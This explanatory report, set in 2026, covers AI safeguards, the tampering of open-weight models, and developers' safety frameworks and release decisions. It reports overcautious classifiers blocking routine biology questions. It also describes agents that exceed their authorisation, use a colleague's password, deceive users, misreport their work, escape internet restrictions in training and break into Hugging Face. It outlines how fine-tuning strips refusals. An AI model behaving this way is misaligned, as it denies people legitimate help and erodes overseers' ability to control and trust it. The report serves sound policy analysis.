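Most of the complaints came from biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Mint carried in June 2026 describes a user who typed "Tell me about mitochondria" and was refused. Derya Unutmaz, a cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, couldn't get an answer even to "hello" and suspected that the biology in his chat history was the reason.

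In its launch post, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes both people who never noticed the classifiers and biologists who could hardly use the model. The rate is much higher than the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The two aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many requests, but much of the gap probably comes from the classifiers' scope, because those in the paper covered weapons while Fable 5's covered biology.

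Anthropic gives two reasons for making the classifier so broad. Dangerous and beneficial biology look alike, since making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

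The classifiers also affected the model's test scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers ran into the safeguards. The effect was small on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those that went to Opus.

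False alarms can hurt the people a safeguard is meant to protect. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Hugging Face had to use an open model to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, because its questions about the incident had set off the security filters on closed models. A company under attack can't always wait for a verification programme to approve it.

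Mowshowitz defends the trade by arguing that users who complain about getting Opus in 5% of cases would otherwise have had Opus in all of them, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone the unguarded model. If he is right, the classifiers widened access. They also let Anthropic change later which requests it restricts. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, but it is more cautious about other hacking requests because the new model is better at them.

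### Refusals that users can remove

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. That training changes the weights, so every copy of the model has its effects. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can remove the refusals. Casper and colleagues say that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

Researchers have tried to make models resist this. They often measure a defence by how many training steps, or small adjustments to the weights, an attacker needs to defeat it. People who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues find that the best of these defences last for several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

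*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) responds to that gap with a common test. The researchers took 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, and tampered with each in nine ways. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit the results would be misleading, because a model that agrees to every request but has lost its competence isn't much of a danger.

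They scored the tampered models from 0 to 1 on how fully, specifically and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Tampering could push all 21 above 0.74. One hardened model's highest score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but hardening had also made it much less capable. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version.

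Hossain and colleagues also applied seven tamper-resistance defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Against this attack, one defence, once tuned, cut the harm score of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07.

The study mostly used small models, although a smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results (0.86 to 0.93). The score also doesn't measure whether a harmful answer would work in practice, and a small model can comply with a request for help with a weapon without giving any useful information.

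Users can also weaken refusals by accident. In the same tests, even training on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard evaluations often miss this, so a company that adapts a model for customer service might not notice that it has weakened the model's refusals.

### Alignment when the user cooperates

Refusal training fails when someone who has the model wants to train the refusals away. Much alignment work, however, concerns behaviour that users want. A hospital that downloads a model to sort its records wants it to follow instructions, report its mistakes and leave other systems alone. The hospital has no reason to train that behaviour away, and the training works as well on its computers as on the developer's.

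Hosting still has an advantage when a model turns out to be badly aligned, because the developer can replace it for every user. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, made it excessively flattering and could lead it to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Casper and colleagues say people download that model more than 3 million times a month. But a host can also change a model that was working well, while the hospital's copy stays the same until the hospital changes it.

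### Knowledge the model never had

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and trains the model not to share it. Data filtering tries to keep that knowledge out by removing documents before training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on such text. The models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects from the filtering.

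This is the most promising result for anyone who wants to publish weights safely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. In their review, Casper and colleagues cite other work that found filtering effective for biology. But Casper and O'Brien also led *Deep Ignorance*, so the review isn't an outside assessment of it.

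The method has a serious gap, because a filtered model still answered questions about biological threats well when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Someone running an open-weight model can connect it to a search engine, and no host monitors what it retrieves. It is unclear how much this matters. Human experts search better than novices because they know what to look for, and models with more knowledge of a subject may also search better, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large models.

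The evidence so far suggests that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about tendencies such as toxic language. Nobody has settled whether it can remove offensive hacking skills without also removing the skills that defenders need. It isn't reliable even in biology, since OpenAI's own researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable text to train on.

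Filtering training data also removes knowledge for every user, whereas Anthropic can block a question about viruses for the public and allow it for a vaccine laboratory. A developer could publish a filtered model and host an unfiltered one, but it would have to train both because filtering comes before training. This option weakens the claim that fear of biological weapons prevents a developer from publishing weights, though it would be expensive for a frontier model and might not solve the problem of hacking.

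### Testing what an attacker could make

If refusals won't last, a developer can at least test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers, acting as attackers, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they used capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

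The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. It may have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was right to test its model after hostile retraining, because this measured the model an attacker would have rather than the one OpenAI was publishing. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

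However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because people used o3 on OpenAI's servers, behind its safeguards, while nobody supervises a copy of gpt-oss. Being weaker than o3 is good evidence of safety only if the "High" threshold is in the right place. The result also applies only to the training methods of mid-2025, and attackers will have better ones to use on the same downloaded weights.

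### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. To find out how a model represents refusal, a researcher has to read and change its activations, and a programming interface that returns only text allows neither. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in open-weight chat models to a single direction in the activations. The finding helps explain why refusal training is so fragile. It also helped people remove refusals, which is evidence against the claim that open research always favours safety.

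Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models only because they could download all of them. Closed models benefit from published research too. Anthropic's probes, which now help the company run its hosted safeguards cheaply, use a method that academics had published years earlier.

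Still, this research requires only that the researcher has the weights, so they may not need to be public. Anthropic's staff study the activations of Mythos 5 without publishing the model. The argument for open weights is that they let outsiders do this work without the company's permission. Whether another kind of access could serve outsiders as well is a question about how to check developers' claims.

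One technical proposal for partly sharing a model is to split it, so that some of the calculation runs on the user's machine and the rest on a server. This slows the model down, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Another is to publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing tools can handle only tens of millions of parameters in practice, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has. Both arrangements restrict access by keeping the developer in control, so they don't show that safeguards can survive in an open model.

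### Whether safety and closure can be separated

The argument that safety requires keeping a model closed is strongest for Fable 5. Publishing its weights would also publish Mythos 5, without the classifiers that keep the public from using the model's full hacking ability. No known training method would stop a determined attacker as well as those classifiers do. Anyone who accepts that the full model is too dangerous for general use should also accept that its weights have to stay private, whatever else Anthropic gains from keeping them so.

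The argument doesn't extend to every model. OpenAI had grounds to publish gpt-oss without hosted safeguards because, in its tests, the most dangerous version its researchers could make still fell short of the threshold. Keeping a model closed also offers hardly any protection if the company screens nothing, keeps no records and sells to anyone.

Good classifiers are a reason to keep a model's weights private, because publishing the weights would make the classifiers useless. But a developer that also wants to limit the hosted model to approved users has to explain why its classifiers aren't good enough for everyone else, or why they would block too much legitimate work.

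Much safety research has no bearing on whether to release a model. But a developer that calls a model safe is relying on particular safeguards, and some of them are lost when it publishes the weights. If its own tests show that the model is dangerous without those safeguards, that is a direct reason not to publish. The same kind of research can also support publication, as it did with gpt-oss.

The table assumes that a user has a copy of the weights and that nobody controls what the user does with it.

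| Method | Does it work without access control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | Not at all | The user can switch them off |
| Account records, identity checks and revocation | Not at all | No host sees the requests |
| Repairs after release | Partly | They reach only users who install the new version |
| Refusal training | Partly | It deters casual misuse, but further training can remove it |
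| Tamper-resistant training | Partly | It can withstand weak attacks but not strong ones |
| Filtering of training data | Partly | It can keep out a field of knowledge, but the user can supply the missing text |
| Alignment training for cooperative users | Works | They have no reason to remove it, though they can damage it by accident |
| Worst-case testing before release | Works | It measures the danger without relying on later control |
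| Interpretability research | Works | It needs the weights, and outsiders can do it freely only if these are open |

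## Do developers' safety tests decide who gets access?

OpenAI published gpt-oss after its worst-case test results stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. A test can settle a release in this way only if the developer has already written down which results matter and how it will respond to them. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to set this out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

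In 2026, safety tests changed what developers released and to whom, but published thresholds explain less of this than one might expect. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test stopping a launch, and it doesn't seem to have involved a published threshold.

### From a test score to a decision

The process has four steps, illustrated here with OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. First, the company describes the ability it is worried about. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets,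 with little or no human guidance.

OpenAI then tests the model and writes a Capabilities Report on whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report covers the protections and how well they work. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

The second step requires more judgement than it appears to. A test produces a score on a set of exercises, while the threshold concerns what the model could do to a well-defended bank or ministry. Nobody can test that directly, so someone has to decide whether the score implies that the model has reached the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It tightened security on that basis more than three weeks before it was ready to say that Astra had reached the level.

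Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In 2024 it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, on the grounds that predefined tests may miss new risks or set off safeguards too early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, asks instead for a strong argument that the danger is contained. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with a basic technical education to make known chemical or biological weapons
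- replacing the rare experts needed to invent new ones
- misaligned AI in a position to commit serious sabotage
- automating research, above all AI research

None of the four is about hacking, although hacking was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Claude Mythos Preview. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risks, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

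Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, an internal body must approve a documented argument that a model is safe before Google can deploy it broadly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025), with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
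| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
| If competitors do less | OpenAI may relax its requirements, on conditions | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its recommended industry standard alone | Google notes that its security measures need wide adoption for full benefit |

### If competitors do less

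OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework update that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

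A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI protects few people by refusing to help criminals with hacking if they can get the same help from another company. But if two companies have clauses like this, each can relax its safeguards because the other did. Promising to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can keep the promise while weakening its safeguards, as long as they stay slightly stronger than the rival's.

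Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. It had originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it scaled up faster than it could follow its own safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer, but version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

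Anthropic argues that overall risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic also writes that this has not yet happened, so it gave up the pledge based on a forecast.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay until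 it does.

If Anthropic builds a model like this while a rival with poor safeguards is two months behind, neither promise applies, because Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead and its competitors are not all careful. Commercial pressure to release would be greatest in this situation. The policy says Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. If Anthropic justified going ahead by citing the risks other companies were already creating, its board and the trust that helps oversee it would have to approve. These are real checks, but they don't commit Anthropic to a particular outcome.

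There is less evidence on Google. ConductAtlas records that Google acknowledged its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. That acknowledgement alone does not entitle Google to relax any of its measures, though it would be a natural reason to give for doing so.

### Limits on dangerous abilities

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI still launched it, but set up a trusted access programme for security work. This mainly burdened legitimate security researchers, who had to prove their identity. In April, OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to approved users only. By August it was loosening the limits on a successor for researchers it trusted, according to a headline in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

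OpenAI applied the same approach to biology on 16 April with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that did considerably better than its public models on chemistry, biology and experimental design. At least at first, only organisations with strict internal controls could use it. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site retelling a TIME article, notes that it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted this model in particular. A spokesperson said the trusted access programme let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk, but did not cite a test result.

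The article also explains why such a result would be hard to get. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, said hacking ability is easy to measure because a tester can see whether a model breaks into existing systems. Biological research takes longer and has many stages, so it is less clear that harm would follow from a public release. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, also raised a fairness problem. Developers find it harder to judge who is a legitimate researcher outside American institutions, so scientists elsewhere may lose access for reasons unrelated to risk.

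GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that, if suitably equipped, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many kinds of well-defended systems, mostly without human help. That made it the first OpenAI model to meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model, limiting its hacking abilities for the public and reserving its full abilities for a small group of testers.

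The assessment restricted OpenAI's own researchers before launch, which the company would have had no reason to do if it wanted only to keep customers away from the model. A Critical model requires stronger safeguards even during development, so in August OpenAI paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new rules. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, told reporters that staff would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs complied. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

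However, Astra's test scores were not the only reason for the new rules. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and although Astra was not involved, the company acknowledged that the incident had shown its safety assumptions to be too weak. It denied that the new rules were solely a response to the break-in. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have tightened its rules because of the evaluations alone.

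The Critical designation also didn't keep Astra off the market. OpenAI can sell a model rated Critical, the highest danger level in its policy, once it judges the safeguards sufficient. This is defensible if the safeguards work, but it means that access depends more on the safeguards than on the threshold. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and again rated it Critical in cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It also rated the model High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had given a public model that rating.

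Google's restriction was much shorter. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, but withheld it from the public "for now" (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Selected cybersecurity workers got it first, through Google's Fairwind programme. Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to follow after more safety testing. Google had not confirmed a date for a general launch (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026).

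That launch came on 13 October and ended a restriction that had lasted 13 days. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, Oberoi (2026) reported that the model was reaching subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans.

Giving defenders a head start is sensible, since they can look for flaws before attackers have the same tool, but two weeks is little time for a large organisation to find and repair flaws. Google did at least state a condition for widening access, and its announcement is consistent with Argon having met it. During the restricted period, the Spanish technology site Xataka (2026) objected that Google had published Argon's results itself and that outsiders could hardly verify them without access.

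On 18 November, Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app with Gemini 4 Neon, which Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026) describes as better at agentic coding (carrying out programming tasks over many steps). Google began releasing Neon to paying customers the day it announced the model. Coding skill is not the same as hacking skill, and Google may have had better safeguards by then. If it didn't, the case for holding back Argon looks weaker.

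### Dangerous abilities and poor alignment

These restrictions all address misuse, and they affect developers' businesses in similar ways. A developer can sell a limited version of a model to the public and a fuller one to organisations it has vetted. It loses some sales but still has a product, and the vetted customers may pay more for the fuller version.

Sorting customers helps much less when the model is poorly aligned. If an agent deletes files without being asked, the person it harms is probably an honest user, and checking that user's identity would not prevent the harm. The developer can restrict what the model can access, retrain it, or withhold it. Training a model to behave better does not remove a dangerous skill, but it might stop the model from exceeding its instructions. Findings about dangerous skills are therefore likely to lead to lasting tiers of access, while findings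 about poor alignment are likely to lead to delays. OpenAI's decisions about Astra fit this pattern.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it told users what work it had done.

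The *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and other outlets repeated its details. In some tests, the model continued with a project without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done.

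Jain explained the result as a trade-off with "laziness", the tendency of a model to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Suppose, for example, that a user asks an agent to fix a program, but the agent lacks the password for a database it needs. A lazy agent would stop, while a persistent one would look for another way in and might find and use a colleague's password from an old file. Training that rewards finished tasks can reward the persistent agent unless it also penalises the break-in.

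There is a strong case for taking OpenAI at its word. The company planned the launch, ran the tests, and then cancelled the launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it has previously unveiled products. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day. The finding concerned how the model behaves towards its users, so withholding it from all of them fits the danger. The decision seems unlikely to have been an excuse to protect OpenAI's market position, because it left the company without a new flagship and gave business customers reason to distrust its latest agent.

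Sceptics can point to the pressures on OpenAI at the time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined calls to slow AI development earlier that month, so releasing a model that had failed the company's own tests would have made him look inconsistent. Executives of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* mentions a coming Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. If an October launch had gone wrong, it could have been very expensive for OpenAI in court.

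These pressures probably did matter, but their effect depends on the test result. A legal threat gives a company much more reason to hold back a model that has done badly than one that has done well. On this reading, the finding was necessary for the decision, though it might not have been sufficient under less pressure.

OpenAI may also have been unable to do what a developer would normally do after finding a fault late, which is to train the model a little more and launch a few weeks behind schedule. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but OpenAI responded by stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. With training stopped, cancelling the October release may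 have been the only realistic choice.

The most persuasive sceptical reading is that OpenAI's safety concerns and commercial interests both favoured halting the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's, saying nobody would ask whether a company should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He meant this as support for OpenAI, but a carmaker that holds back such a car is also protecting its sales. Businesses likewise don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its work. The case therefore shows that an alignment test can stop a launch, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model served customers very well while endangering other people.

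The cancellation was also only a moderate setback for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was already out, and OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the cancelled model would have come out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training with internet access cut off, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until the next year, but the report does not link this to the shelved model.

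It is harder to establish what changed between the two versions. Mowshowitz reads the system card as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra is about as well aligned overall as GPT-6 Astra, but more likely to leave out obstacles it knows about when it reports to a user. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be far better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the older public version. But the comparison suggests that OpenAI bases release on an overall judgement, in which gains on one measure can make up for losses on another.

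Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had warned about this kind of fix in September. He said that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily address the cause, and that OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement held outside those tests.

Mint reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though both had shown a tendency to take unauthorised actions. The tests differed, so there may be a good reason for treating the models differently, but OpenAI hasn't published a pass mark that would let outsiders see whether there is.

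OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for misaligned AI. Its three tracked categories cover what a model can do, not whether it stays within scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers alignment and preparedness in separate chapters. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI, but it concerns sabotage that could make a global catastrophe substantially more likely, which is much more serious than deceiving a user about a programming task.

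### Developers as their own examiners

Critics object that a company that writes the thresholds, runs the tests and grades the results can reach whatever answer it wants. Connor Leahy, who reproduced GPT-2 as a student and now works for the campaign group ControlAI, based this objection on the separation of powers. He told TIME that we don't let companies decide how much poison they can put in a child's drinking water, even if we disagree about how well the government does that job.

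Anthropic has supplied some of the best evidence for this objection. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists perverse incentives among the company's reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic to add very costly protections or even pause, so the company had a reason not to make that declaration. In February 2026, Anthropic also acknowledged that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

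OpenAI's position is also awkward because it is rewriting its framework just as its models reach the framework's thresholds. It says the changes tighten the framework, and the pauses in August support that. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis of Google's framework, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement.

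Developers have a serious argument for running their own tests. Dangerous abilities change quickly, and a regulator that settled on its tests in 2024 would have been measuring the wrong things by 2026. The people who know a model best work for the company that built it. Developers also accept some checks on their work. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment, and its system card includes alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, protects staff who report breaches, and lets the trust that oversees it request an outside review. It also recommends that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

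Developers can also point to their conduct. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra based on its own staff's evidence. A company that always judged itself leniently would not have done either. Still, outsiders can see when a developer reports a bad result, but they cannot count the cases in which it decided a borderline result was good enough.

Anthropic's old policy also shows how hard it is to fix self-assessment with stricter rules. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop selling, the company has a strong reason not to find that it has crossed it. A milder consequence makes it easier for the company to be honest, but the finding then does less to restrict access. OpenAI, for example, could call Astra Critical and start selling it two days later. Having someone who loses nothing when a model fails run the tests would ease this conflict, and in September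 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded outside evaluators.

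## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. No rule required the company to withhold the model. Anthropic published much more about its tests than OpenAI had about GPT-2, so outsiders have more evidence about the reasons for the decision. Sceptics also suggested other reasons, including publicity and a shortage of computing capacity.

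According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, or to stage practice attacks. According to Anthropic's system card, the terms allowed only cybersecurity uses.

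Anthropic also said that before a wider release, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. It gave no date, and no score that the safeguards had to reach.

### The hacking results

An attacker needs to find a software flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Anthropic reported large gains in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to do both. According to its system card, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

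*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. In one, models tried to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version. In another, models looked for ways to crash programs from about 1,000 open-source projects, and the researchers graded the worst crash on a five-step scale that ended in full control of the program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate tests, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

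| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits (Anthropic) | 181 | 2, in several hundred attempts |
| Full control of an open-source program, from about 7,000 starting points (Anthropic) | 10 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack (AISI) | 22 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed (AISI) | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. The most worrying evidence of misuse risk in Carlini and colleagues' post is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic does not report how often such attempts failed.

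Anthropic's largest claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, is the hardest to check because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Professional reviewers examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent its most serious findings to reviewers first, so the 198 may not represent the rest. For some findings, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Outsiders cannot judge the document's contents from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, they can use the hash to confirm that the company already had it in April.

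AISI's results matter more because it doesn't sell the model, but its simulated company network was an easy target. Nobody was defending the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed a second simulation, which involved attacking an industrial plant. In a May update, AISI reported that a newer version had completed the plant attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the company attack in 6.

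Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. That is a large jump, but it also implies that other developers would reach the same level soon. Anthropic expected many of them to do so within 6 to 12 months.

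### What the written policy required

According to a footnote in section 1 of the system card, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy does cover remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It also decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

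The hacking results informed Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview, but the company could have released the model in April without breaking its own policy, and it could end the restriction at any time.

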